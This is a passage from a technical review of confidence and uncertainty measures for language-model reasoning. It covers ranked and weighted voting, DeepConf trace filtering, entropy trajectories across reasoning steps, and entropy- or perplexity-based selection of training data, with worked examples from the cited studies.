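Selecting by confidence is more useful where voting isn't possible. In code generation, two correct programs rarely have identical text, so there is usually no most common answer. Selecting the program with the highest self-certainty did better than greedy decoding for both models Kang and colleagues tested on this task, and its accuracy rose with the number of programs generated.

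### Voting by rank

Weighted voting depends on the scale of the scores. Kang and colleagues avoided this by ranking the N attempts from most to least confident and giving the attempt with rank r this many votes:

votes = (N − r + 1)^p

Setting p to 0 gives every attempt one vote, as in majority voting. With a very large p, the top-ranked attempt alone determines the answer. With p = 1, the six attempts in the example get 6, 5, 4, 3, 2 and 1 votes, and the answer 15 wins with 9 votes, against 6 each for 12 and 18. The winning answer is 12 with p = 0.3 and 18 with p = 3.

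The best setting of p averaged 56.5% accuracy across the four sets of questions, about 0.4 points above majority voting. Settings from 0.3 to 1.2 did almost as well, but p = 2 was about 0.5 points worse than majority voting. With the reasoning model DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B and 64 attempts, the best setting reached 88.1%, compared with 87.6% for majority voting and 84.1% for choosing the highest self-certainty. That result comes from a single trial on one difficulty level of MATH.

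Kang and colleagues also tried choosing the answer whose attempts had the highest average self-certainty. On MATH, this method's accuracy fell from 46.9% with eight attempts to 32.9% with 64, compared with 49.1% for taking the first attempt that gave an answer. The average doesn't reflect how many attempts support an answer, so the method can choose an answer from one overconfident attempt over an answer shared by 50.

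The methods rank in the same order even when the confidence score is trained on graded answers. In *From Hidden States to Stated Confidence*, the most confident of 16 attempts was right on 77.8% of TriviaQA questions, compared with 78.6% for majority voting and 79.1% for weighted voting. At least one attempt was correct on 87.2% of the questions, so weighting achieved only a small part of the possible improvement.

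### Filtering out attempts with a weak stretch

Another option is to discard the least confident attempts before the vote. Fu, Wang and colleagues (2026) do this in *Deep Think with Confidence* with a method called DeepConf. Its confidence score for a token is the average negative log-probability of the few most likely candidates. The score is high when one candidate has nearly all the probability, because the others are then very improbable. With two candidates, probabilities of 0.99 and 0.01 give 2.3, while an even split gives 0.7.

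DeepConf then averages this score over a sliding window, originally 2,048 tokens long, and can score the trace by its lowest window average. Suppose one trace of 10,000 tokens has a confidence of 12 except for a stretch of 1,000 tokens at 6, and another has a confidence of 11 throughout. The first has the higher overall average, 11.4, but its lowest window averages 9.1, so DeepConf would rank the second trace higher with this score. Other versions use the last 2,048 tokens or the lowest 10% of windows.

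*Deep Think with Confidence* describes a strict filter that keeps the top 10% of traces and a lenient one that keeps 90%. The remaining traces take part in a weighted vote. The method can also save computation by filtering during generation:

1. Complete a first batch of traces and use their scores to set a cut-off.
2. Start more traces, and stop any whose current window falls below the cut-off.
3. Hold a weighted vote among the finished traces.
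4. Stop sampling when the leading answer has a large enough share of the vote or the budget runs out.

The window length has to suit the traces. *Is Token Confidence Just Chain Length?* (2026) points out that a trace shorter than the window is scored by its mean confidence, so the method can't detect a weak stretch in it. *Efficient Test-Time Inference via Deterministic Exploration of Truncated Decoding Trees* (2026) used 64-token windows for problems with shorter solutions. *Confidence Geometry Reveals Trace-Level Correctness in Large Language Model Reasoning* (2026) found that how well the least confident 10% of windows predicts correctness depends strongly on window length.

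Filtering traces by confidence seems to improve on majority voting more than weighting them does. *Inference Time Optimization with Confidence Dynamics* (2026) reports a new method that beat majority voting by 5.4% on average, mean-confidence weighting by 4.8%, and the version of DeepConf that keeps the 10% of traces with the most confident final tokens by 1.7%. By subtraction, mean-confidence weighting is only about 0.6% ahead of majority voting, and the DeepConf version is about 3.7% ahead. These two methods measure confidence over different parts of the trace, so filtering may not account for the whole difference.

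### Estimation error and model error

Zhou, Tan and colleagues (2025), in *A Theoretical Study on Bridging Internal Probability and Self-Consistency for LLM Reasoning*, explain the trade-off between voting and perplexity by splitting the error of a confidence estimate in two. Let p be the probability that a single attempt reaches a certain answer, and let c be 1 if that answer is correct and 0 if it isn't. If the estimate is right on average, then:

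expected squared error = average of (estimate − p)² + (p − c)²

The first term is the estimation error, which arises because the number of attempts is limited. The second is the model error, which remains however many attempts there are.

Majority voting estimates p as the share of attempts that reach the answer, so its estimation error with n attempts is p(1 − p)/n. If the model reaches the correct answer 60% of the time, this error is 0.024 with 10 attempts and 0.006 with 40. The model error is 0.16 in both cases.

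What Zhou, Tan and colleagues call perplexity is, in their theory, the sequence probability of a response. The software knows this number exactly once the model has produced the response, so the only source of estimation error is a response that never appears. With p now standing for the probability of one particular response, the estimation error is:

(1 − p)ⁿ × p × (2c − p)

The first factor is the chance that all n attempts miss the response, which shrinks exponentially as n grows. A response with a probability of 0.1 has only a 1.5% chance of being absent from 40 attempts. But if its probability is one in a million, which would be high for a long trace, it will almost certainly be absent, and the advantage over voting disappears.

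Sequence probability also tends to have a larger model error than voting. A correct response with a probability of one in a million has a model error of almost 1, because most of the correct answer's probability is spread over other wordings. Voting combines all the wordings that lead to the same answer.

Zhou, Tan and colleagues prove that majority voting never has a larger model error than sequence probability, under the idealized assumptions that the number of attempts is infinite and that every wrong response leads to a different answer.

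The order of the two methods depends on the second assumption. Suppose a model can write only three responses, a correct one with probability 0.2 and two wrong ones with probability 0.4 each. If the wrong responses give different answers, both methods have a total model error of 0.64 + 0.16 + 0.16 = 0.96. If they give the same answer, that answer has probability 0.8, and voting's model error rises to 0.64 + 0.64 = 1.28. The model error of sequence probability stays at 0.96, so the order reverses.

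Both methods would choose a wrong answer in either case. Squared error measures how close the scores are to 0 and 1, and a method can lower it without ever ranking the right answer first.

### Combining probability with voting

RPC, a method proposed in the same paper, discards low-probability responses and then adds up the probabilities of the remaining responses that give each answer. The table shows accuracy in percent for two models. InternLM2-Math-Plus-7B generated 64 responses per question on MATH and 128 on the other sets, and DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B, a reasoning model, generated 16.

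| Question set | InternLM2: lowest perplexity | Majority | RPC | R1-Distill: lowest perplexity | Majority | RPC |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MATH | 47.0 | 50.6 | 52.0 | 81.8 | 82.0 | 82.8 |
| MathOdyssey | 27.4 | 28.3 | 31.6 | 60.0 | 57.2 | 61.1 |
| OlympiadBench | 7.3 | 11.1 | 11.1 | 21.7 | 21.9 | 22.8 |
| AIME | 6.0 | 9.4 | 9.7 | 72.9 | 70.4 | 76.5 |

RPC did at least as well as majority voting everywhere, but its gain varied by model. For a third model, DeepSeekMath-RL-7B, the gain was between 0.01 and 0.57 points. For the reasoning model, lowest-perplexity selection beat majority voting on two sets. The probabilities for that model covered only the text after its reasoning trace, so this result isn't evidence about the perplexity of the trace.

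The experiments don't seem to use the same quantity as the theory. On OlympiadBench, lowest-perplexity selection with InternLM2 had 7.3% accuracy and 86.9% calibration error, which implies an average confidence of about 94%. The sequence probability of a full solution could hardly be that high. The researchers probably used the geometric mean of the token probabilities, as in ordinary perplexity, and the theory's exponential rate doesn't apply to that mean.

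If most responses have similar weights, much of the improvement over majority voting must come from the discarding step. The results fit this. With InternLM2, weighting without discarding matched majority voting's best result on MATH with half as many attempts, but did not reduce the number needed on MathOdyssey or OlympiadBench. Adding the discarding step reduced the number by at least 50% on all four sets.

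### Wrong answers that coincide

Majority voting works best when wrong attempts disagree with one another. Althoubi tested whether reasoning changes the chance that two wrong attempts at the same problem give the same answer. If five attempts are wrong and four of them give the answer 15, then 6 of the 10 possible pairs match, so the chance is 0.6. The test used eight attempts per problem from two Qwen3 models, with reasoning mode on and off.

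| Benchmark | Qwen3-8B: reasoning off | On | Qwen3-32B: reasoning off | On |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MATH-500 | 0.38 | 0.51 | 0.30 | 0.49 |
| AIME | 0.14 | 0.26 | 0.10 | 0.19 |
| AMC | 0.22 | 0.25 | 0.16 | 0.59 |
| GPQA-Diamond | 0.65 | 0.77 | 0.61 | 0.74 |
| MMLU-Pro | 0.60 | 0.75 | 0.59 | 0.77 |

Wrong answers matched each other more often when reasoning was on in all ten comparisons. If reasoning made no difference and the comparisons were independent, the chance of this would be 1 in 1,024, but they aren't fully independent because they involve only two models. Most of the individual differences are uncertain, and four of the ten confidence intervals include zero.

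The models also make fewer errors with reasoning on, so the problems they still get wrong may be unusual. Althoubi repeated the comparison on problems that each model got wrong at least twice in each mode. Nine of the ten comparisons had enough such problems, and in all nine, wrong answers matched more often when reasoning was on.

Even so, voting is no less useful overall when reasoning is on. Reasoning makes the remaining errors harder to outvote, but it also cut the share of problems on which fewer than half the attempts were correct from an average of 37% to 14%. On MATH-500, voting among eight attempts removed about a quarter of the errors made by a single attempt, both for reasoning models and for other models.

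### Weighted votes rarely change the answer

Althoubi then tested whether confidence could correct wrong majority votes, using seven ways of weighting the votes. Six used one signal each, including log-probability, token entropy and length, and the seventh used a fitted combination of all six. Testing each method with eight models on five benchmarks gave 280 comparisons with majority voting.

None of the comparisons showed a significant improvement after correction for the number of tests. Before the correction, five had p-values below 0.05, fewer than the 14 expected by chance.

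The weighted and plain votes agreed in 98.5% of cases. One of the seven weights was agreement between attempts, which can only reinforce the majority, but the other six also rarely changed the outcome. Where the two votes differed, the weighted vote was right 56.3% of the time. If the plain vote was right in all the other cases, weighting improved accuracy by about 0.2 percentage points.

### When confidence in the answer goes with error

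Surprisingly, the fitted combination also sometimes counted higher confidence against an answer. For Qwen3-8B, the log-probability of the answer tokens had a weight of +0.129 with reasoning off but −0.176 with reasoning on. For Qwen3-32B, the weight was negative in both modes, at −0.080 with reasoning off and −0.379 with it on.

Althoubi suggests that when a trace is long, the model settles on an answer before writing it down. The probability of the answer tokens then reflects how firmly the model settled on that answer, and settling firmly can be a bad sign on problems that the model gets wrong.

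This is weaker evidence than a direct test of answer confidence. The formula also includes agreement between attempts, which had the largest weight in every model. If confidence and agreement usually rise together, a negative weight on confidence may only correct for counting the same information twice. Althoubi fitted the formula once per model, on MATH-500, and reports no margins of error. Qwen3-8B with reasoning on got only about 170 of its 4,000 MATH-500 responses wrong, so a few problems could have determined the sign of the confidence weight.

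### Answer entropy and token entropy

Two of Althoubi's signals are called entropy, but they perform very differently. The token entropy of the answer had an average AUROC between 0.45 and 0.62, depending on the model. For Olmo-3-Think-32B, its AUROC ranged from 0.39 on MATH-500 to 0.80 on AIME. Answer entropy, calculated from the eight final answers, had an average AUROC between 0.83 and 0.88 for every model.

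Answer entropy has the same value for every attempt at a question, so it can flag a doubtful question but can't help choose between the attempts.

It also misses errors that all the attempts share. If all eight give the same wrong answer, answer entropy is zero, just as it is when all eight are right. Althoubi cites a 2025 study by Tan and colleagues in which a related measure, semantic entropy, had an AUROC of 0.88 for detecting ordinary errors but only 0.46 for errors repeated in all 15 samples.

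### Whether the results conflict

Althoubi's results are compatible with the small gains from ranked voting. An improvement of 0.4 percentage points is two problems on MATH-500, the largest of the five benchmarks, so a test of that size would be unlikely to detect it. The average improvement on that benchmark was 0.15 points.

Small gains in accuracy can still allow large savings in computation, such as the 46% that Taubenfeld and colleagues found when they weighted votes by the probability of a "yes". This is because majority voting improves slowly as attempts are added. Kang and colleagues found that going from eight attempts to 64 on GSM8K raised its accuracy from 89.4% to 91.0%, or about half a point for each doubling. A method that adds half a point can therefore match majority voting with roughly half as many attempts.

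Althoubi didn't test filtering, so the results provide little evidence about it. Eight attempts are also too few for a strict filter, because keeping the top 10% would leave at most one attempt, which is the same as choosing the most confident one. With 512 attempts, about 51 would remain for the vote.

RPC's gain of 6 points on AIME is harder to reconcile with Althoubi's results, because it came from a reasoning model with only 16 attempts. The gain may come from discarding responses or from scoring only the text after the reasoning trace. Testing each change separately on the same attempts would show which one matters.

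## How uncertainty changes from step to step

A 500-token trace with an entropy of 0.128 nats at every token has the same average entropy as one with 0.1 nats at 490 routine tokens and 1.5 nats at the ten where the model chose between two methods. Several studies from 2026 therefore keep the values in order and look at whether uncertainty falls, rises or jumps as the reasoning proceeds.

Token entropy requires no extra compute, but it measures uncertainty about the next token only. Answer entropy measures uncertainty about the final answer. To calculate it, one cuts the trace after each step, has the model finish it several times and computes the entropy of the resulting answers. This requires extra samples at every step, although *STEP* avoids them on multiple-choice questions by reading the probabilities of the options.

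Token entropy can stay high after the model has settled on an answer, because it could still word the next step in several ways. Entropy is low while the model copies numbers from the question, because the next token is easy to predict, even though the answer may still be very uncertain.

### Answer entropy after each step

*Entropy Trajectory Shape Predicts LLM Reasoning Reliability* (Zhao, 2026) tested whether a steady fall in answer entropy predicts a correct answer. Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct wrote one solution to each of 300 GSM8K problems, and Zhao sampled five completions after every step. A rise in entropy of more than 0.01 nats from one step to the next counts as a violation of the steady fall.

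The two traces below are invented. Each split shows how many of the five completions gave each answer, so 3–2 means three gave one answer and two gave another.

| | Step 1 | Step 2 | Step 3 | Step 4 | Step 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trace A: split | 2–1–1–1 | 3–2 | 3–1–1 | 4–1 | 5 |
| Trace A: entropy | 1.33 | 0.67 | 0.95 | 0.50 | 0 |
| Trace B: split | 4–1 | 4–1 | 5 | 5 | 5 |
| Trace B: entropy | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

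Trace A has the larger total fall in entropy, 1.33 against 0.50, but it has one violation, at step 3. Trace B has no violations even though its entropy mostly stays constant, because a "steady fall" only requires that entropy never rise.

Of the 221 traces without violations, 152 were correct (68.8%), compared with 37 of the other 79 (46.8%), an odds ratio of 2.5. The correlation between the total fall and correctness was −0.06, which is indistinguishable from zero. Zhao concludes that the shape of the trajectory matters, but not the size of the fall.

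Easy questions may explain much of this contrast. If all five completions agree after the first step and keep agreeing, the total fall is zero, there are no violations, and the answer is probably right. A large total fall is possible only when uncertainty starts high.

Violations can also occur by chance. Suppose the model would give one answer 80% of the time and another 20% throughout the trace. With five samples per step, the measured entropy would still rise at about a third of the steps. The number of violations therefore partly measures how unsure the model is in general. Zhao tried to account for this by controlling for the agreement among three full attempts at each problem, along with the length of the trace and the question. The odds ratio fell only to 2.37, so difficulty probably isn't the whole explanation, but three attempts give only a rough measure of difficulty.

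Zhao also ran the test on the full GSM8K test set and on MATH-500. Accuracy fell with each additional violation, as the table shows. The number of problems is in brackets.

| Violations | GSM8K | MATH-500 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 93.2% (898) | 63.7% (135) |
| 1 | 86.4% (302) | 43.4% (173) |
| 2 | 72.3% (83) | 24.2% (120) |
| 3 or more | 63.9% (36) | 9.7% (72) |

These counts imply an AUROC of about 0.65 on GSM8K and 0.72 on MATH-500. Length may explain some of that, since a trace with more steps has more chances of a violation. Zhao controlled for length only in the 300-problem test, where the absence of violations gave an AUROC of just 0.591.

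The size of the effect is also uncertain. The model solved 63% of the original 300 problems, which Zhao drew at random from GSM8K, but about 90% of the full set. That difference is far too large to be chance, so something else about the runs must have differed. Three more runs of 300 problems gave accuracy gaps of 5 to 14 percentage points, compared with 22 in the original. The gap was in the same direction every time, including for Mistral-7B, where it was 35 points.

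The method needs no labels, but it uses about 1,500 tokens per problem, compared with 831 for three full attempts. Keeping the 74% of problems on which three attempts agreed most gave an accuracy of 70.6%, slightly better than the 68.8% for traces without violations. Keeping the 74% with the fewest steps gave 65.6% and required no extra samples.

### Calibration at the first and eighth steps

Zhao also converted the average log-probability of each step into a confidence between 0 and 1, and compared it with whether the final answer was correct. The calibration error grew from 0.186 at the first step to 0.312 at the eighth. These figures cover different sets of problems, because all 300 solutions have a first step but only 25 or 42 have an eighth (the paper's tables give different counts). The increase therefore may not mean that models become more overconfident as they reason.

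The conversion formula can't give a confidence above 0.818, and at the first step every value was between 0.802 and 0.818. With confidence nearly constant, the calibration error is the gap between about 0.81 and the accuracy. At the first step, that is 0.81 − 0.63 = 0.18. If confidence was similar at the eighth step, an error of 0.312 means the model got about half of those problems right. Problems that need eight steps are probably harder, which would explain the larger error even if the model's confidence didn't change during a trace. Comparing early and late steps of the same solutions would show whether this is the reason. Zhao found no significant trend (p = 0.45).

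### Slope and linearity of token uncertainty

In *Tracing Uncertainty in Language Model "Reasoning"*, Grünefeld, Højer and colleagues (2026) describe each reasoning trace by a profile of how its uncertainty changes. They calculate three measures at every token: token entropy, the product p(1 − p) for the produced token's probability p, and the sensitivity of that probability to small changes in the model's weights. They then repeat the calculation for the model's eventual answer instead of the next token, which takes a second pass through the model at each position.

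This gives six series of values per trace. The profile reduces each series to five numbers: the averages over the first quarter, middle half and last quarter, the slope of a fitted straight line, and r², which measures how closely the values follow that line. For example, entropies of 0.8, 0.6, 0.4 and 0.2 have a slope of −0.2 and an r² of 1. The same values in the order 0.8, 0.2, 0.6, 0.4 have a slope of −0.08 and an r² of 0.16, although the average is 0.5 in both cases.

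Grünefeld and colleagues combined the 30 numbers into a prediction with a logistic regression, which they fitted to graded answers separately for each model and dataset. The regression therefore needs labels, although the profile itself doesn't. On GSM8K, the regression's AUROC ranged from 0.727 to 0.807 across five models with 0.5 to 8 billion parameters. Self-certainty had an AUROC of 0.491 to 0.728, but it wasn't fitted to graded answers.

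The best result, 0.807, came from Qwen2.5 with half a billion parameters. The same model's profile reached only 0.519 on ProntoQA, a set of small logic puzzles, even with the regression refitted to that dataset.

These figures don't show how much slope and linearity contribute, because the profile also includes average levels and the paper doesn't test the two separately. The five numbers from next-token entropy alone gave an AUROC of 0.68 to 0.79 on GSM8K, so the other 25 add fairly little for most models.

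Grünefeld and colleagues also report an AUROC of up to 0.801 from the first 300 tokens, and suggest that errors can be detected early. On GSM8K, 300 tokens may not be early, because an ordinary model's whole solution can be shorter than that. The solutions in Zhao's test averaged 235 tokens. The result would mean more for reasoning models, which write longer traces.

Wrong traces generally had higher token entropy throughout, and their entropy fell less. The paper's abstract also describes entropy as falling more steeply in correct traces, but its discussion describes the reverse. Entropy followed a straight line more closely in correct traces for Llama-3.1-8B, but in wrong traces for the reasoning models. Without graded answers, someone using r² therefore wouldn't know whether a high value indicates a correct trace or a wrong one.

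### Entropy around the first error

A slope can miss a sudden jump when a solution goes wrong. Zhu, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Dissecting Failure Dynamics in Large Language Model Reasoning*, looked for such jumps in traces by DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B on problems from two school competitions. They split the traces at blank lines and had Gemini 3 Pro label each segment as valid or invalid, and people checked the labels. They called an invalid segment that directly follows a valid one a failure onset.

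Average token entropy spiked at the onset of an error relative to the surrounding segments, and invalid segments had higher entropy overall. More than 85% of onsets came in the first 30% of the trace. Onsets come early partly because the model keeps writing after a mistake. An error at token 2,000 is halfway through a 4,000-token trace, but only 20% of the way through a 10,000-token one.

Even if entropy spikes at the average error, most spikes may occur elsewhere. Suppose a trace has 100 segments, an error begins in one of them, and entropy spikes at 60% of error onsets and 10% of other segments. Only about 6% of spikes would then mark the onset of an error. Consistent with this, Wen and colleagues found that the least probable token in each step was a poor guide to the first error.

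False alarms matter less if responding to them takes little compute. When Zhu and colleagues restarted failed traces from the last valid segment, more than 20% reached the correct answer in at least one new continuation. They used this result to build a method called GUARD. If the first token of a new segment has higher entropy than 90% of earlier tokens, GUARD generates three short continuations and keeps the one with the lowest average entropy. It does not use the correct answer while running.

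GUARD raised the average accuracy of a 7-billion-parameter model on eight benchmarks from 51.3% to 59.8%. It also includes a rule that ends the reasoning if the model writes "Wait" near the token limit. Without that rule, accuracy was 53.0%, so the restarts alone raised accuracy by only 1.7 points.

### Conflicting results on AIME 2024

*ERR+* (Jiang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) reports that entropy falls more sharply in correct traces than in wrong ones, and bases a training reward on this difference. On AIME 2024, its average entropy curve declines markedly for correct attempts and stays higher for wrong ones. But *Understanding Reasoning in LLMs through Strategic Information Allocation under Uncertainty* (Kim, Luo and colleagues, 2026) plotted token entropy on the same contest and found that it fell similarly in right and wrong solutions. Neither paper gives an AUROC for the difference.

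The type of model may explain much of the disagreement. Jiang and colleagues studied reasoning models and measured only the reasoning before the final answer, though they don't say which model produced their curves. Kim and colleagues used Qwen2.5-Math-7B and Qwen3-14B-Base, which were not trained to write long reasoning traces. Such models rarely correct their own mistakes. Among six of them, none corrected itself and then reached the right answer in more than 44 of 4,800 responses.

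Their wrong solutions often degenerate instead. In five of these models, 58% of wrong responses showed repetition, invented facts, a change of topic or a similar breakdown. In one case, Qwen3-8B-Base was still repeating the same algebraic identity at step 245. Repeated text is easy to predict, so token entropy can fall even though the solution is making no progress. In a reasoning model that keeps generating new doubts, entropy would instead stay high in wrong traces.

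The curves also show different quantities. Kim and colleagues plotted entropy by reasoning step. Jiang and colleagues plotted a running mean of entropy over all tokens so far, then smoothed it and stretched every trace to the same length. A running mean depends on trace length. If entropy is 0.6 for the first 1,000 tokens and 0.2 afterwards, the running mean is 0.40 after 2,000 tokens and 0.24 after 10,000. This would tend to exaggerate the fall in long traces, which are more often wrong, so it probably doesn't explain why entropy fell more in correct traces.

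Problem difficulty might explain the difference in entropy between correct and wrong attempts. Jiang and colleagues pooled attempts at all the problems, drew 16 random samples from them and divided each sample into correct and wrong attempts. The correct attempts must come disproportionately from easier problems, where entropy may fall faster whether or not an attempt succeeds. They compared attempts at the same problem only once, using a single pair.

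They also describe correct traces as having larger and more frequent drops from one token to the next, which is a separate claim from a falling average. Entropies of 0.1, 1.1, 0.1, 1.1 and 0.1 contain two large drops but no overall decline. For any trace:

total of all drops = total of all rises + (first value − last value)

Over thousands of tokens, the last term is tiny by comparison, so the total of the drops mostly measures how jagged the curve is. Jiang and colleagues found that total rises and total drops were almost equal on GSM8K, which fits this.

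An entropy score can be useful even when right and wrong traces have similar average entropy curves. For Qwen2.5 on GSM8K, Grünefeld and colleagues found that the two average curves overlapped and fell similarly, apart from gaps in some stretches. Yet the regression based on next-token entropy alone had an AUROC of 0.788 for that model.

### When falling entropy tracks the truth

A fall in answer entropy means that the model is settling on an answer, which may be the wrong one. Gonzàlez I Català, Montañez and colleagues (2026), in *The Stepwise Informativeness Assumption*, define a condition under which settling on an answer goes with getting closer to the truth. Over all the steps that reduce answer entropy, the following must be positive:

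average of ln(probability of the correct answer after the step / probability before it)

Suppose a model gives two answers a probability of 50% each, and a step raises one of them to 90%. Answer entropy falls from 0.69 to 0.33 nats whichever answer rises. The log probability of the correct answer changes by +0.59 if that answer rose and by −1.61 if it fell to 10%. The average change is therefore positive, as the condition requires, only if more than 73% of such steps favor the correct answer.

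Even then, entropy may not distinguish right answers from wrong ones. If the model moves towards the correct answer in 90% of traces and the wrong one in 10%, the average is +0.37, so the condition holds. But entropy follows the same path in every trace, so its AUROC is 0.5. For falling entropy to work as a confidence score, it must also fall differently in right and wrong traces.

Whether the condition holds should depend on training. Gonzàlez I Català and colleagues prove that if the reasoning in the training data carries information about the answers that follow, a model that matches the data closely enough inherits this property. The proof doesn't require those answers to be correct. They argue, but don't prove, that the link to correctness comes from later training, either on correct solutions or with rewards for correct answers.

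They tested the idea on sixteen models and four question sets. At several points in each trace, they measured the answer entropy and the negative log-probability of the correct answer, then calculated the correlation between the two. A positive correlation means the correct answer becomes more probable as the model becomes more certain. The table shows the average correlations for six models before and after they were trained to follow instructions.

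| Model | GSM8K: before | After | MATH: before | After |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2-2B | −0.53 | 0.52 | −0.56 | 0.21 |
| Gemma-2-9B | −0.30 | 0.64 | −0.62 | 0.51 |
| Llama-3.2-3B | −0.36 | 0.58 | −0.20 | 0.04 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | −0.32 | 0.76 | −0.39 | 0.49 |
| Qwen2.5-3B | 0.68 | 0.74 | −0.10 | 0.01 |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 0.78 | 0.87 | 0.29 | 0.73 |

Including the other two question sets, the correlation was higher after the training in 23 of 24 comparisons. But the Qwen models already had strong positive correlations on GSM8K before the training, so it isn't always necessary.

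Part of the increase may reflect higher accuracy. The correlation for a trace is usually positive when the model reaches the right answer and negative when it reaches a wrong one, so a model that gets more questions right will tend to have a higher average correlation.

A 7-billion-parameter reasoning model distilled from DeepSeek-R1 had a correlation of 0.80 on GSM8K but −0.77 on MATH, the lowest in the study. Gonzàlez I Català and colleagues attribute weak results on MATH to problems that are too hard for the models. That explanation seems unlikely for this model, because Jiang and colleagues measured 92% accuracy on MATH-500 for a distilled DeepSeek-R1 model of that size. One possible cause is a token limit that cut off the model's long traces.

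Computing the correlation requires the correct answers, so it can't serve as a confidence score. It can help someone decide whether to trust a label-free score based on answer entropy for a particular model and type of question. The correlation tests the condition only indirectly, because checking the condition at every step would have taken too much computation.

### Uniform information density

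According to the uniform information density hypothesis in linguistics, speakers tend to spread information evenly over what they say. The information in a word is its negative log-probability, so less probable words carry more. If the same pattern holds for reasoning traces, sound steps should carry similar amounts of information, and a sudden peak would suggest a leap in the argument.

One could measure how much uncertainty varies between steps, without labels, by averaging the negative log-probability of the tokens in each step and calculating the variance of those averages. For example, a trace with three equally long steps that average 0.3, 0.3 and 0.3 has the same perplexity as one whose steps average 0.1, 0.1 and 0.7, but the variance is zero in the first trace and 0.08 in the second.

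Evenness is different from a steady decline, because a perfectly even trace would stay equally uncertain from start to finish. Zhu and colleagues found spikes in uncertainty where failures began, which fits the idea that peaks are a bad sign. Jiang and colleagues report larger drops in correct traces, which conflicts with that idea because a large drop can only follow a high value. Low variance can also be misleading, because a model stuck repeating one line produces very even text.

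## Using the scores to select training data and as rewards

A model trained to raise its confidence score can do so by getting more answers right, but also by becoming more confident in wrong answers or by writing more predictable text. Using the score only to flag answers avoids this problem because it doesn't change the model.

Suppose a model gives one of two answers to each of 100 questions. On 70 questions it picks the correct answer 60% of the time, and on the other 30 only 40% of the time, so its average accuracy is 54%. Rewarding low answer entropy pushes the model towards the answer it already gives more often. If it ends up always giving that answer, accuracy rises to 70% and answer entropy falls from 0.67 nats to zero on every question. But the model now always gives the wrong answer on 30 questions, and more training of this kind can't help because entropy is already zero.

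Using a score to select training data carries less risk. Developers calculate it on finished traces, which the model can't change.

### Removing steps by perplexity

*Stepwise Perplexity-Guided Refinement for Efficient Chain-of-Thought Reasoning in Large Language Models* (Cui, He and colleagues, 2025) uses perplexity to shorten worked solutions. The method recalculates the perplexity with each step removed in turn, then drops the step whose removal leaves it lowest. If removing a step hardly changes the perplexity, the step was probably unnecessary.

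They based this on a test with three simple tasks: solving linear equations, finding derivatives and calculating time differences. They removed random steps from the worked examples in a prompt, then measured the perplexity and accuracy of Llama-3-8B's responses. The correlations between the two were −0.69, −0.997 and −0.85. Judging by the reported p-values, each correlation comes from only about 7 to 10 versions of the examples. The test also compares prompts, not individual responses, so it doesn't show that a response with lower perplexity is more likely to be correct.

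Deleting a step can leave a gap in the reasoning. In one problem, a class has 40 students, 4 are absent, and three-quarters of the rest are in the classroom. Without the step 40 − 4 = 36, the next calculation uses the number 36 before it has been derived. The method can instead merge the two steps into (40 − 4) × 3/4 = 27.

The table shows accuracy, in percent, on converting numbers between bases, with the original 12-step examples and with shortened ones.

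| Model | 12 steps | 9 steps: perplexity | 9 steps: random | 6 steps: perplexity | 6 steps: random |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-70B | 95.6 | 94.4 | 86.6 | 90.6 | 81.6 |
| Llama-3-8B | 62.4 | 60.0 | 52.4 | 49.8 | 41.8 |

Choosing steps by perplexity clearly beats choosing them at random. With nine steps, Llama-3.1-70B's responses also shrank from 147 tokens to 111. But the smaller model lost over 12 points when half the steps were deleted, so some of those steps were useful to it.

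Cui and colleagues also trained models on shortened solutions to school and competition problems. Using perplexity to choose what to delete again gave a better balance of accuracy and length than deleting at random. Two older models learned more from solutions shortened using Llama-3-8B's perplexity than from solutions shortened using their own. One suggested reason is that a weaker model's perplexity depends more on wording and notation, which would be another case of perplexity measuring fluency.

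### Training on short traces

Hassid and colleagues tested whether models learn better from short traces. They had QwQ-32B write ten responses to each of 1,000 questions, then built three training sets from the shortest, longest and random responses. They trained two Qwen2.5 models on each set. These are the accuracies in percent:

| Training traces | 32B: mathematics | 32B: GPQA | 7B: mathematics | 7B: GPQA |
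|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shortest | 57.9 | 64.8 | 18.0 | 40.3 |
| Random | 56.3 | 62.5 | 18.2 | 39.1 |
| Longest | 56.0 | 63.7 | 16.8 | 38.5 |

In mathematics, training on short traces helped the larger model slightly and made no real difference to the smaller one. Most of the larger model's gain came from one contest with 30 problems. Both models' mathematical reasoning was about 6% shorter than after training on random traces.

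The experiment doesn't separate the effect of brevity from that of correctness. The paper doesn't mention removing wrong responses, and QwQ-32B's shortest responses tend to be right slightly more often than randomly chosen ones. The larger model may therefore have learned from solutions that were more often correct as well as shorter.

### Selecting traces with high entropy

Li, Ma and colleagues (2026), in *Unified Data Selection for LLM Reasoning*, prefer training traces with a lot of entropy, even though low entropy tends to go with correct answers. They argue that high-entropy tokens mark the points where a model chose between approaches, and that traces with many such choices are more instructive. Their score adds up the entropy of the 0.5% of tokens in a trace that have the highest entropy. For a 10,000-token trace, that is 50 tokens, so if each has an entropy of 2 nats, the score is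 100. A 2,000-token trace whose top 10 tokens have the same entropy scores only 20.

They trained Qwen3-8B-Base on 20% of a large set of mathematical traces, using several selection rules. The table shows average accuracy on seven sets of competition problems.

| Traces selected | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Lowest sum over the top 0.5% of tokens | 11.8% |
| Random | 23.9% |
| Highest average entropy | 25.5% |
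| Highest average over the top 0.5% of tokens | 26.0% |
| Longest | 29.1% |
| Highest total entropy | 29.2% |
| Highest sum over the top 0.5% of tokens | 31.3% |
| All traces, without selection | 31.8% |

Li and colleagues reject the plain average because thousands of easy tokens dilute the few important ones. Dilution can't fully explain the plain average's weak results, because averaging over only the top 0.5% of tokens avoids it and does hardly better. Neither average accounts for length. The three best selection rules all favor long traces, and simply choosing the longest gains 5.2 points over random selection, compared with 7.5 for the best rule.

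The two studies made different comparisons, which may explain why this result seems to conflict with the results on short traces. Hassid and colleagues chose between responses to the same question. Choosing the longest traces from a whole collection also selects harder questions and gives the model more text to learn from.

A second experiment supports this explanation. Li and colleagues sampled 32 responses per question from a 7-billion-parameter reasoning model and kept only the correct ones. When they trained on two responses per question, the high-entropy rule reached 30.1%, random selection 28.9%, the longest responses 28.8% and the lowest-entropy responses 27.3%. Selecting the lowest-entropy responses from all questions together reached only 10.9%, so much of the score's effect comes from which questions the selected responses come from.

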